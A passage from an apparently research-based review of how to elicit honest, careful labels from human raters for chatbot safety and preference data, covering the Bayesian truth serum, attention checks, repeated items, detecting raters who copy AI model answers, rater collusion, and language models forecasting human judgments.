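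This method handles the well-known taboo better than forecasts do, because it compares the group's view with the majority's and doesn't depend on anyone being surprised. But it relies on patterns in past ratings, so it may miss a new coded insult, and it can make a group seem more united than it is. Fleisig and colleagues warn that predictions are no substitute for including the people concerned, and recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more labels from a community.

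All these methods require information that a company may not have. Recruiting by group requires raters to disclose personal details, and Fleisig and colleagues note that in some countries it may be unsafe for members of a persecuted group to identify themselves. Grouping raters by how often they agree avoids this, but works only if the raters have judged many of the same items. A forecast question requires no personal details and can reveal a concern on a single item, even if it comes from people nobody thought to recruit. For example, raters with a rare allergy might notice that a recipe could kill them.

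## Does a forecast question make careless raters work harder?

A forecast question might make careless raters slow down, because it is hard to say how many people would object to a chatbot's reply without reading it. Much of the hope for this effect rests on an experiment in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011). Workers in the experiment did content analysis, answering set questions about some material, so the results come from a task with right and wrong answers.

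### The 2011 experiment

Shaw and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and compared 14 social and financial incentive schemes with a control group. Workers did better than chance overall, though their accuracy varied a lot with the difficulty of the task. The Bayesian truth serum and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers worked best, while the other schemes generally had weak effects. Shaw and colleagues conclude that workers were more accurate when they had to think about their peers' responses in advance and had money at stake. Workers in India did significantly worse than workers in the United States under every scheme.

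The truth serum gives workers an extra question, a promise that good answers will earn more, and an explanation of a scoring method that few of them will have seen before. Any of these could have improved their work. For example, workers who found the scoring confusing may have read the material more carefully to be safe.

A company can penalise disagreement without asking raters for a forecast. So if the penalty worked about as well as the truth serum, the forecast question may not have caused the improvement. But a penalty for disagreeing would be a poor choice for safety labels, because it would discourage the few raters who see a harm from reporting it.

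One later labelling study comes close to separating these explanations. Chung and colleagues paid people a flat fee to forecast how others would see a face, but the forecasters did not also give their own view, so the study can't show whether forecasting improves a rater's own label.

A cleaner test would randomly assign raters to four groups, one for each combination of having a forecast question or not and being offered a bonus for good work or not. A fifth group could answer an unrelated question of the same length, to check whether any interruption makes people pay more attention. All five groups would label the same items, including some with known answers.

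### How a careless rater fills in a forecast

The easiest way for a rater to avoid thinking about a forecast is to answer 50 percent. A single such answer doesn't prove carelessness, since honest people often give it when they are unsure. But a rater who predicts that 50 percent of other raters will object to a cake recipe, and predicts the same for instructions to overdose, probably read neither. A company can therefore detect this habit by including a few items on which nearly everyone agrees.

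A careless rater can also copy their own answer into the forecast, predicting 90 percent "unsafe" after clicking "unsafe" and 10 percent after clicking "safe". This is harder to detect because honest people also project their own views. In the "Repent" sandwich-board experiment, the two sides' estimates were 40 points apart. The copying rater's gap is 80 points, which is suspicious but not conclusive. A better check is to take only the items that a rater called "safe" and see whether the forecasts still rise and fall with the actual votes, since a copier's forecasts would stay at 10 percent.

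A rater can earn more by repeating one well-chosen number than by trying. Suppose a batch contains 40 replies that 5 percent of the pool would call unsafe and ten that 30 percent would. A rater who types "10" every time has a typical error of 10 points. A careful rater whose forecasts are right on average but vary by 15 points has a larger typical error, so a company that pays for accuracy would pay the careless rater more.

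The company could instead check how well each rater's forecasts correlate with the true shares. The correlation would be about 0.55 for the careful rater and near zero for someone who typed random numbers near 10. If the shares are estimated from only five votes per item, the careful rater's correlation drops to about 0.34. That is still detectable over 50 items, but over ten items a random forecaster would often do as well by luck.

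A low correlation doesn't prove that a rater was careless, however, because careful raters can also know little about other people, especially if they come from a small group. Krueger and Clement's students had a correlation of just 0.07 between their estimates and the truth, and nothing suggests that most of them weren't trying.

The reverse mistake is harder to avoid. A rater who skims for keywords might predict that 40 percent of raters will object to anything containing the word "gun" and 2 percent to anything about cooking. These forecasts would track the votes fairly well, and no statistical check could distinguish this rater from a careful one with modest insight. A rater may also work hard on the forecast because it earns money, then choose the label without much thought.

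### What the extra question costs

Google's raters spent roughly 44 seconds on each image. If a forecast took another ten seconds, each rater's session would last about eight minutes longer and cost about $5 more at the same hourly rate. (Ten seconds is a guess, and it would be too little for a graded scale that needs five percentages.)

Longer sessions could also make careless rating worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists exhaustion and lack of expertise among the ordinary reasons for poor labels. The eight minutes might be better spent having the rater judge 11 of the images again, so that the company could see whether the answers stayed the same.

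### Questions with known answers

The usual way to catch careless raters is to check some of their labels against an expert's. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows why this works badly for preference data. In its model, a careless rater judges a share of the items properly and flips a coin for the rest. On an item where 60 percent of people prefer reply A, a perfectly careful rater will agree with an expert with ordinary tastes only 52 percent of the time, and a rater who always flips a coin will agree 50 percent of the time. A company would need thousands of checks to tell these two raters apart. On an item where 95 percent prefer A, the careful rater agrees with the expert about 90 percent of the time, and the coin-flipper still agrees 50 percent of the time.

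Real preference data contain many close calls. On three of the four public datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked items per rater to distinguish full care from partial care. If each rater labels 1,000 items a week, experts would have to recheck a few hundred per rater, at which point the company could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

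A company can use far fewer checks if it chooses them well. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend check questions whose answers are highly certain and whose format resembles the ordinary items. Raters who can recognise the checks need to pay attention only to those. In an experiment on Prolific, such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the common survey check, an instruction to click a particular option.

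If the check items all have very certain answers, a rater who reads everything but guesses on the difficult replies will pass every check. The checks also need a mixture of correct answers. All five of Google's check pictures were harmless, so a rater who clicked "not at all" harmful for everything would have passed.

### Paying for effort

Known answers can also determine pay. *Golden Questions* analyses a contract that pays every rater a base fee and gives a bonus to those who pass the checks. A few dozen checks are enough to distinguish full effort from none, but raters can also reduce their effort by small amounts, and one who cuts it by 5 percent still has a good chance of passing.

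*How Humans Help LLMs* calculates the company's loss from this, compared with an ideal world where it could see each rater's effort. Under an all-or-nothing bonus, going from 25 checks to 100 makes the loss about 2.4 times smaller. If pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed, the loss becomes about four times smaller. The paper proves that no other kind of contract can reduce the loss faster as checks are added. These results assume that raters calculate what each bit of effort is worth to them, which real raters may not do.

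Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan want to pay raters for effort without checking their answers against known ones. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* proposes a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement for raters who compare pairs of replies. The researchers model effort and truthfulness separately, since a rater can read carefully and then lie, or answer sincerely after a glance. They list three properties a good scheme should have but write that they "hope to prove" theirs has them, so it is not yet a tested alternative to the truth serum.

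### Asking the same question twice

A company can also show raters some items twice and count how often they repeat their answer. This compares each rater only with themselves, so it works even when tastes differ. Suppose a fully careful rater gives the same answer 95 percent of the time, and a coin-flipper does so 50 percent of the time. If the company repeats 20 items and requires at least 16 matches, a careful rater will almost always pass, and a coin-flipper will pass less than 1 percent of the time. The test is much worse at catching raters who are careless on only some items. A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the items would still pass 86 percent of the time.

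*How Humans Help LLMs* finds that repeating items works better than expert checks over a wide range of conditions, especially when most comparisons are close. But its model assumes that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picks the first reply, or always clicks "safe", would answer every repeat the same way and pass. The company could catch the first habit by swapping the order of the replies when it repeats an item, and the second by adding a few clearly unsafe items.

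Repeats and known answers are impractical when a chatbot's own users do the rating, because each user asks different questions. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing users two replies from models of different strength. If people in general prefer the stronger model's reply 70 percent of the time, attentive users should choose it about 70 percent of the time and users who click at random about 50 percent. Over 100 comparisons, that difference is easy to see. Filtering users this way improved the models that Cai and Li then trained. However, a careful user who likes the weaker model's style would look careless.

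### Raters who contradict themselves

Even careful raters can give inconsistent answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer rating questions without a settled opinion. In one dataset, a rater scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Raters who passed attention checks also contradicted themselves, and raters' age, politics and other traits hardly predicted these contradictions.

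Ghafouri and colleagues take their evidence about harm from a dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. They found three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing, and in 16.7 percent of cases a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

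Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests, but the paper's appendix gives smaller numbers. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters, instead of from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11.3 percent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7 percent, so the 18.6 percent figure may combine the two. The verdicts were also unusually easy to change because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests.

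The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency reflects weak opinions, a company that weights all raters equally will get labels that are too lenient.

The consistency measure is open to doubt, though. The researchers grouped requests by theme, such as self-harm, instead of repeating items, and checked how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that rater's scores. But a theme can include both a worried parent's question about warning signs and a request for methods, which a careful rater should score very differently. A rater who gives 85 to anything that mentions self-harm will look more consistent, and probably stricter too.

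Neither dataset includes forecasts, so nobody can yet say whether a forecast question would pick out the same raters. There are reasons to expect it wouldn't. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 might have predicted every time that nearly everyone would find it fine, since a rater with no firm opinion can still know what other people think. The stricter, more consistent raters might also forecast badly. If they assume that others share their standards, they will predict too many objections, and a company that drops inaccurate forecasters would lose some of the raters whom Ghafouri and colleagues would keep.

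Repeating items would measure consistency more directly, and it needn't be expensive. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of a $5,000 labelling job would add $250. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That adds little work when each person rates 2,000 items, but it would add 30 to 40 percent for Google's raters, who saw about 50 images each.

### Raters who paste in an AI model's answers

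Raters can now avoid the work by asking a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated from keystrokes and writing that 33 to 46 percent of workers used AI models for a summarising task on Mechanical Turk. That figure may not apply to labelling, where a click is already quick. But AI use is also harder to detect in labelling, because a click leaves no text to examine.

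A forecast question offers little protection against raters who use a chatbot, because they can ask it for the forecast too. In Amin and colleagues' study, language models forecast more accurately than individual people did. A rater who pasted in a model's forecasts could look unusually attentive and earn a bonus for it. They would probably also pass checks with obvious answers and give similar labels to repeated items.

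Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look instead for agreement between raters that an AI model's labels can't account for. The company first has a model label the items. It then takes two items that the model labeled the same way and compares a rater's answers with a colleague's. The rater gains a point for matching the colleague on the same item and loses a point if the rater's answer on one item matches the colleague's answer on the other.

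Suppose the model labels 100 replies safe, but careful people would call 20 of them unsafe. In the ideal case, two careful raters agree on every reply. Their answers on different replies match about 68 percent of the time, and subtracting this from their 100 percent agreement on the same reply gives an average score of 0.32. A rater who copies the model says "safe" every time. This matches a careful colleague 80 percent of the time, whether the comparison uses the same reply or different ones, so the copier scores zero. A rater who always clicks "safe" without using a model also scores zero.

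Zhang and colleagues tested the method on labels for 3,459 social media comments and on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies. They replaced some real raters with simulated cheaters that copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the probability that a real rater scored higher than a simulated cheater, averaged over many mixtures of cheaters. A score no better than guessing would give 0.50.

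| Labels | Simple agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Agreement the AI model can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferences | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On the three kinds of safety label, the new method barely improved on agreement beyond chance, which requires no AI labels. It helped much more on preference data, and held up better when the mixture of cheaters was unfavourable. In the worst tenth of cases, its figure for preferences was 0.77 or lower, compared with 0.43 or lower for agreement beyond chance. Labelling half of the items with the model was usually enough to beat the older method.

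These conditions were favourable because the company and the cheaters used the same model. When the models differ, the company's labels explain less of what the cheaters have in common. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several likely models and using the lowest result. They also treated all the original raters as honest, though some may already have been cheating. Some of the original raters scored below the average cheater.

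The score can also be unfair to honest raters. Someone who reads every reply and happens to agree with the model will look as if they copied it. A pharmacist who is the only rater to recognise dangerous doses would earn nothing for objecting to them, since no other rater objects. A low score is therefore a reason to check a rater's work, not to refuse payment.

More recent research applies peer prediction to models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answers by how much they help predict other models' answers, which doesn't help a company find raters who copy a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues' method doesn't reliably catch raters who form their own view and then mix it with the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues write that detecting this kind of cheating may require checking many labels against known answers.

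## Does it keep raters honest when they have a reason to misreport?

A rater can read every reply carefully and still misreport, whether to look decent or to stop a chatbot from discussing a political subject. In theory, the Bayesian truth serum pays raters less for such answers. The main experiments testing this used brand names, research misconduct, coin tosses and opinions about social groups rather than safety labels.

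### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec tested the serum with questions that could expose a false answer. In their first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised and forecast how many others would recognise each. A third of the items were invented, so anyone who claimed to recognise an invented item was lying or mistaken. Some people also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. In a second experiment with 117 students, this reward was 25 cents per item, and people whose pay depended on their serum scores saw what they had earned after each answer.

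The table shows the percentage of invented items that people claimed to recognise.

| Experiment | Ordinary pay | Ordinary pay, plus a reward for claiming | Truth serum | Truth serum, plus a reward for claiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 42 | 14 | 14 |
| Second | 24 | 55 | 13 | 16 |

The serum reduced false claims in both experiments and nearly cancelled the effect of the reward for lying. It hardly changed how many real items people recognised, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to say yes. In the first experiment, people paid according to the serum also spent about a minute longer on the questions, which suggests some of the improvement came from taking more care.

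Weaver and Prelec set the payments so that honesty would pay better. In the first experiment, someone who claimed to recognise everything could earn about $4 extra, while an honest person had roughly a one-in-three chance of winning $25. The Bayesian truth serum also couldn't correct sincere mistakes. In the second experiment, 54 percent of the people paid under it claimed to know the invented grammatical term "interjunction", probably because it resembles "interjection".

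The researchers had told people that the scoring rewarded honesty, and that claim alone might have made them more honest. In a third experiment, the researchers showed 27 people their payments without explaining them or asking for honesty. These people made fewer false claims as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments themselves. A company that showed raters such payments after each safety label would also reveal which answers were surprisingly common.

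The serum did better than a signed oath to tell the truth. When everyone earned 15 cents for each item they said they recognised, people paid under the serum claimed to recognise 21 percent of the invented items, compared with 52 percent for people who had signed the oath.

Weaver and Prelec's last experiment is closer to the problem of raters who want to look good. People voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to a US arts agency. Support was 44 percent when the donation was real and 76 percent when it was hypothetical. Adding the serum to the hypothetical vote lowered support to 47 percent. Only 114 people took part, divided among four groups, so these percentages are imprecise.

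### Admitting to bad research practices

Psychologists have a stronger reason to hide their own misconduct. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked 2,155 academic psychologists in the United States whether they had ever used each of ten questionable practices. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people according to their scores and donated to charity instead. They told one group that the donation would depend on how truthful its answers were, as measured by the serum, and told the other group only that there would be a donation.

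Admissions were clearly higher in the serum group for two of the ten practices. In that group, 22.5 percent admitted stopping data collection early because they had found the result they wanted, compared with 15.6 percent in the other group. Similarly, 35.0 percent admitted presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it, compared with 27.0 percent. More people in the serum group also admitted falsifying data, 1.7 percent compared with 0.6 percent, but that difference could be due to chance.

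Nobody could check whether the extra admissions were true. John and colleagues assume they were, since people rarely confess to things they haven't done. The serum group also received a stronger request to tell the truth, and the researchers could not separate the effect of that request from that of the donation.

### Coin tosses and dice

*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) tested the serum on many more people. The researchers asked 3,854 Mechanical Turk workers to toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for every "heads" they reported. Some workers were also told that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would receive 50 cents. These workers reported 47 percent tails, compared with 43 percent for the rest. Honest reports would average 50 percent, so the serum group overreported heads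 by less than half as much.

The theory behind the serum doesn't explain this improvement, because one person's coin toss is no evidence about anyone else's. Someone who tosses heads and someone who tosses tails should expect the same score for reporting "tails". Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the workers may have become more honest because they believed an algorithm could catch them lying. They ruled out higher pay as the cause, because raising the other workers' pay to match did not make those workers more honest.

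In a second experiment, 3,007 workers rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Workers scored with the Bayesian truth serum exaggerated less, whether or not they could see each answer's current score.

Seeing the scores did matter in a third experiment, in which 1,904 workers chose their own pay for a quiz, from 10 cents to $1. Fewer workers asked for the full dollar under the serum. When the screen showed the scores, more workers asked for 80 cents. Frank and colleagues think this revealed a group willing to work for 80 cents. But the workers with the highest scores won $1.50, so some may have picked 80 cents because it was scoring well.

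### Two studies in which the serum failed

Both failures appeared in registered reports, where researchers submit their plan for review before collecting data. This makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The first study, *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022), repeated an earlier experiment in which the serum had changed people's answers to four of seven philosophical questions, on subjects such as torture, free choice and the nature of truth. The new study had 706 participants in Britain, in four groups. One group received ordinary pay, another had a chance of a bonus for "quality", and a third made a forecast after each answer for ordinary pay. The fourth group had the full serum, with forecasts, a bonus and an explanation that the scoring rewarded truth.

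The serum did not significantly change the answers to any of the seven questions, compared with ordinary pay. One question narrowly missed the significance threshold of 0.007, with a p-value of 0.007006. Schoenegger and Verheyen say the study could have missed small effects.

They also report weak evidence that making forecasts changes people's own answers. The group that only made forecasts differed significantly from the ordinary-pay group on one question and from the serum group on another. But these comparisons treated one group's answers as if they were free of chance variation, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. Tests that allowed for chance in both groups found no significant differences between any of the four groups. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a forecast question alone makes raters change their labels.

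People had no obvious reason to lie about determinism or the nature of truth, so the serum may have had little dishonesty to correct. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) used more sensitive questions, asking 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". They expected people under the serum to admit to more of these views.

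The opposite happened. On a scale from 10 to 50, agreement averaged 25.0 with ordinary pay and about 23.0 in the two serum groups, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Everyone made forecasts, so forecasting can't explain the gap. Taken individually, most of the ten statements showed no clear difference. Answers to three moved significantly towards what the researchers considered the more acceptable view, and answers to one moved the other way.

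Neville and Williams say they may have misjudged which views people are embarrassed to hold. One of the three statements was that younger people are usually more productive at their jobs than older people. Most of the sample was under 45, so agreeing may have been the easy answer, and disagreeing may have shown more thought. If so, lower agreement doesn't prove people were less honest.

### Why the results might differ

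Participants who don't believe in the scoring have no reason to change their answers. Neville and Williams tried to build trust by paying one of the serum groups its first bonus halfway through the study, but this made no detectable difference. The payment may also have confused people, since only 76 percent of that group could later say what share of participants would earn a bonus, compared with 96 percent of the other serum group.

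Misunderstanding the formula is a less likely cause, because the successful studies didn't explain the formula either. Neville and Williams even adapted their description of the serum from Frank and colleagues' description.

Weak stakes are a more plausible explanation. In the coin experiment, a worker could earn at most 5 cents by lying about every toss, while the bonus was 50 cents. In the study of social attitudes, people could earn up to £1 in bonuses, but honesty might mean admitting an ugly opinion to the researchers. Even a large bonus might not help if people think the researchers will judge them. Someone who reads that an algorithm will score their truthfulness may also feel watched and give the answer they think the researchers want.

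Weaver and Prelec had warned that the serum might not be enough for stigmatised behaviour, and suggested that anonymity might do more for honesty there. Paying people according to their answers makes it hard to keep them anonymous. John and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the money to charity, which may be one reason their results were better.

The evidence for the serum is therefore strongest when people lie for small amounts of money. Raters who exaggerate offence to look decent are more like the people in the study of social attitudes. For them, a company might do better to collect labels anonymously and pay a flat fee.

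### Honesty is only one stable outcome

In theory, honesty is a rater's best choice if everyone else is honest, but other patterns of behaviour can be just as stable. Suppose all 100 raters toss a coin instead of reading the medical reply, and all forecast 50 percent. Each answer gets about half the votes, as forecast, so both score about zero. A rater who reads the reply can't earn more than the others.

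With α set to 1, honest raters also average zero, so raters as a group would earn the same money for much less work by tossing coins. A company can make honesty pay more by lowering α, but the advantage may be tiny. If α is 0.5 and honest raters all forecast 15 percent for the medical reply, they average about 0.04 points each, which is a fifth of a cent per item at 5 cents a point.

The serum can even reward lying when many other people lie. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, one group earned 10 cents for each item they claimed to recognise and nothing for their serum scores, which the researchers calculated anyway. Claiming to recognise an invented item scored an average of 0.23, while denying it scored 0.08, because people had made more false claims than the group had predicted.

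*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether real people settle on honesty under a later version of the 2005 peer prediction method in which players make no forecasts. In the study, 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played 861 games based on a Halloween story. Each player secretly received M&M's or gummy bears and told a clown which they had. One kind of house gave out mostly M&M's and the other mostly gummy bears, so a player's own sweet was evidence about what the others had. Players in the peer prediction games stayed in the same small group for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of the others' earlier claims.

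In the first version, a player earned $1.50 for a round if they and another player both claimed M&M's, and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears. Players in honest groups could expect only 91 cents a round. By the end, everyone was always claiming M&M's in about 46 percent of the games, while players had settled on honesty in no more than about 5 percent. When a match on either candy paid $1.50, players in 36 percent of games settled on claiming gummy bears, the slightly more common candy.

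Gao and colleagues then changed the payments so that a group would not want to make the same claim every time. In one version, a player could earn more by making a different claim from the rest of the group, and in another, unanimous claims paid only 15 cents. Few groups settled on a fixed set of claims, and none settled on honest reporting.

A flat payment of 90 cents a round worked much better, and two thirds of players were honest throughout. But these players also played alone and didn't see anyone else's claims, so the flat payment may not be the only reason they were more honest.

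Safety raters would probably find it harder to coordinate than these players did, because they usually can't see one another's answers and aren't told that false reports are acceptable. Publishing running totals, as the Peer Truth Serum does, would make coordination easier. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where an honest answer takes much more effort than a strategic one. Rating long replies may be such a task, since raters have to read them, whereas these players only had to look at a sweet.

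### How a small group can change the label

Some raters care more about the final label than about their pay. If a company uses the surprisingly popular rule, these raters can change the label by misreporting their predictions, without changing any votes.

Suppose 12 of 100 raters call a reply unsafe, and raters forecast on average that 14 percent would. The rule labels the reply safe because fewer raters called it unsafe than forecast. If the 12 objectors had each forecast 1 percent instead of 20, the average would have fallen to 11.7 percent and the label would have changed to "unsafe". Under a majority vote, they would have needed 39 more raters to agree with them.

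A group can also suppress a warning, such as the "unsafe" label that the rule gives the medical reply. If everyone had forecast that 15 percent would vote "unsafe", 18 of the raters who said "safe" could change the label to "safe" by forecasting 99 percent instead, because this would raise the average forecast above the actual "unsafe" vote of 30 percent.

Requiring a minimum gap of three points between votes and forecasts would stop the 12 objectors, who can lower the average by at most 2.4 points. But it would also make warnings easier to suppress, since it would take only 15 raters instead of 18.

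Paying raters by the truth serum rewards the group for cheating, even though a false forecast lowers each rater's prediction score. When 12 of 100 raters say "unsafe", a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.17 points less than a forecast of 20 percent. But if all 12 make the false forecast, they also lower the geometric mean of the forecasts for "unsafe", which raises the information score for that answer by 0.36. With α set to 1, each of the 12 gains 0.19 points overall, at the expense of the other 88 raters.

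It does give each member of a group that colludes a reason to betray the others. A rater who makes the false forecast alone loses about 0.14 points, and a member of the group could gain 0.14 by secretly forecasting honestly while the rest cheat. But at 5 cents a point, 0.14 points is worth less than a cent, which may not deter people who care about the outcome.

The experiments on the serum don't test this kind of conflict. Everyone in Frank and colleagues' experiments had the same reason to lie. Frank and colleagues say the serum might perform worse, for example, in surveys of Democrats and Republicans on a polarised issue.

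### Paying for comparisons without forecasts

In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment scheme for preference data based only on raters' choices between pairs of items, so raters have no forecasts to manipulate.

Suppose Ana compares replies A and B to the same prompt. The company adds a third reply, C. Ben compares C with B, and Carla compares C with A. If Ana prefers A, she has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, so she should expect C to do better against B than against A. Two raters match if both prefer the reply listed first in their pair or both prefer the second. The company pays Ana more if she matches Ben and less if she matches Carla.

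| Order implied by Ben's and Carla's choices | Ana's points if she chooses A | Ana's points if she chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then C, then B | 2 | −2 |
| B, then C, then A | −2 | 2 |
| C beats both, or loses to both | 0 | 0 |

Suppose Ana prefers A and therefore puts the chance that C beats B at 60 percent and the chance that C beats A at 40 percent. She can expect 0.4 points for choosing A and −0.4 for choosing B. The company could add two points to every payment so that no rater owes it money.

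This payment removes the incentive that Gao and colleagues' players exploited. If all raters choose at random, or all choose the first reply, they average zero points. Chen and colleagues prove that when all raters use the same strategy, no stable strategy pays more than honesty, though reversing every answer pays just as much.

The proof covers only strategies that depend on which reply a rater prefers, so it doesn't cover a shared shortcut such as always choosing the longer reply. If everyone did that, C would fall between A and B in length about a third of the time, and Ana would earn two points each time it did. She would average 0.67 points, more than in the honest example above. Raters could discover this shortcut without talking to each other, and the company would end up training its chatbot to write longer replies.

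The method also assumes that raters share an underlying ranking and differ only by chance. This requires that if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C even more often. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for the quality of chatbot replies, but say it may fail when preferences are polarised, as in politics. A rater who likes blunt replies and knows that most others prefer polite ones could earn more by choosing the polite reply. As with the truth serum, the raters with the most reason to misreport may be those whose values differ from the majority's.

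A company would also have to collect more data. Many preference projects compare only two replies to each prompt, but this method needs at least three. Chen and colleagues show that a project can always meet the method's requirements, but it may need up to six times as many comparisons.

The researchers tested the payment on an existing dataset in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They chose 249 women of similar age and background, partly so that their tastes would fit the theory. More than 75 percent of the women would have earned a positive amount when the payments were based on everyone's real preferences, but only about half would have when all the answers were replaced with random ones. A woman who answered at random while the others were honest would usually have earned less.

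A second test used a version of the payment designed for social networks, which rewards people when their answer matches a friend's and penalises them when it matches a stranger's. In data on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, honest answers about whether they listened to Lady Gaga would have earned 0.37 points on average, and random answers almost nothing.

In both tests, the researchers calculated what people would have earned from answers they had already given. Nobody saw the payment rule or had a chance to exploit it, and the researchers compared honest answers with random ones rather than with deliberate lies. Their model also leaves out raters who want to distort the ranking. Researchers could run a trial with paid raters, give some of them a bonus whenever a particular chatbot wins, and check whether the payment rule stops them from favouring it.

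## Can a language model supply the forecast instead?

Forecast questions make raters' sessions longer, and Amin and colleagues found that language models predicted different genders' judgments better than individual people did. A company could therefore ask people only for their own labels and have a model forecast how the pool, or a group within it, would judge. In another design, several models replace the raters, labeling each item and forecasting one another's answers. The company then uses the truth serum or the surprisingly popular rule to combine the results.

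### Forecasting how many people will object

In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what share of people would find a text offensive. They prompted nine models, with up to 122 billion parameters, and trained four small ones on raters' answers. The texts came from three datasets, DICES (81 ratings per item on average), D3CODE (33) and POPQUORN (9).

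Some versions of the prompt also described one rater's age, gender or other traits. The model then had to predict whether that rater was more or less likely than people in general to object to the text, and whether they would call it offensive.

| Information in the prompt | Average error, prompted models | Average error, trained models | Items with a forecast below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 19.4 points | 16.0 points | 37.1% |
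| Text and a rater's profile | 17.2 points | 14.8 points | 26.9% |
| The same, with reasoning about the profile | 16.9 points | 14.6 points | 25.6% |

It is odd that a profile helped, because the share of the whole pool that objects doesn't depend on which rater the prompt describes. Wang and colleagues think the profile led the models to account for differences between people. Without a profile, the models forecast near-unanimous approval far too often. Only 16.8 percent of the items drew objections from fewer than 10 percent of people. Much of the improvement also came from averaging one forecast per rater, which for DICES means about 81 forecasts per item. A single forecast with a profile was only about one point better than a forecast from the text alone, and half a point better for trained models.

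Simulating raters one at a time worked less well. When the researchers averaged the models' yes-or-no predictions for individual raters, even the best version was off by 21 points.

The best trained version's forecast was roughly as accurate as an estimate from six votes. If 30 percent of the pool objects to an item, an estimate from n votes has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, and the trained version's squared error was 0.037. Some of that error is chance in the human ratings, especially in POPQUORN, and allowing for it raises the figure to about eight votes. A forecast this accurate would help a project with three labels per item, but would add little to the 32 or so that Google collected for each image.

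### Forecasting how a group will differ

Wang and colleagues found a much weaker signal for groups. Models instructed to reason about the profile could partly identify which groups objected more often across a whole dataset, but models given the profile without this instruction usually predicted no difference.

A company that wants to catch minority concerns needs to know which items a group will judge unusually. For a post on a historically sensitive subject, one trained model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would be more likely than most people to object, even though Japanese raters objected less than others overall. Such successes were rare, and only the prompted models that reasoned about the profile beat chance on this test, by less than four percentage points.

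The models had little signal to detect, because no single trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation between raters of the same item. The two commercial models in the study, GPT-4o-mini and Haiku 4.5, were also small, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

Older models did even worse. In 2023, Weerasooriya and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer as a member of one American political party and judge how offensive a comment would be to a member of another. Its answers agreed more with the majority verdict of nine automatic classifiers than with the human raters.

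Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, asked GPT-4 for its own safety verdicts on the 350 DICES conversations that 112 people had rated. Its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the share of people who called each conversation unsafe, compared with 0.51 for the typical rater and 0.72 for the average of three random raters. But when asked which of two ethnic groups had found a conversation more unsafe, GPT-4 did no better than chance.

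GPT-4's errors also followed a pattern. In 17 of the 27 conversations that it labeled safe but most raters labeled unsafe, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal or personal matter. Collecting more verdicts from the same model would not correct this difference in standards.

### Training automated raters on split votes

Developers increasingly use language models, called autoraters, to choose the better of two replies. Most autoraters learn from a single verdict per pair, which doesn't show how much people disagreed. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to output the probability that a member of the target population would prefer the second reply.

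Their most successful method uses one vote per pair. The model states a probability and receives a score under the same quadratic rule as in Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum. The average score is highest when the probability matches the true share of votes, so the model can learn to report the split without seeing two votes on the same pair.

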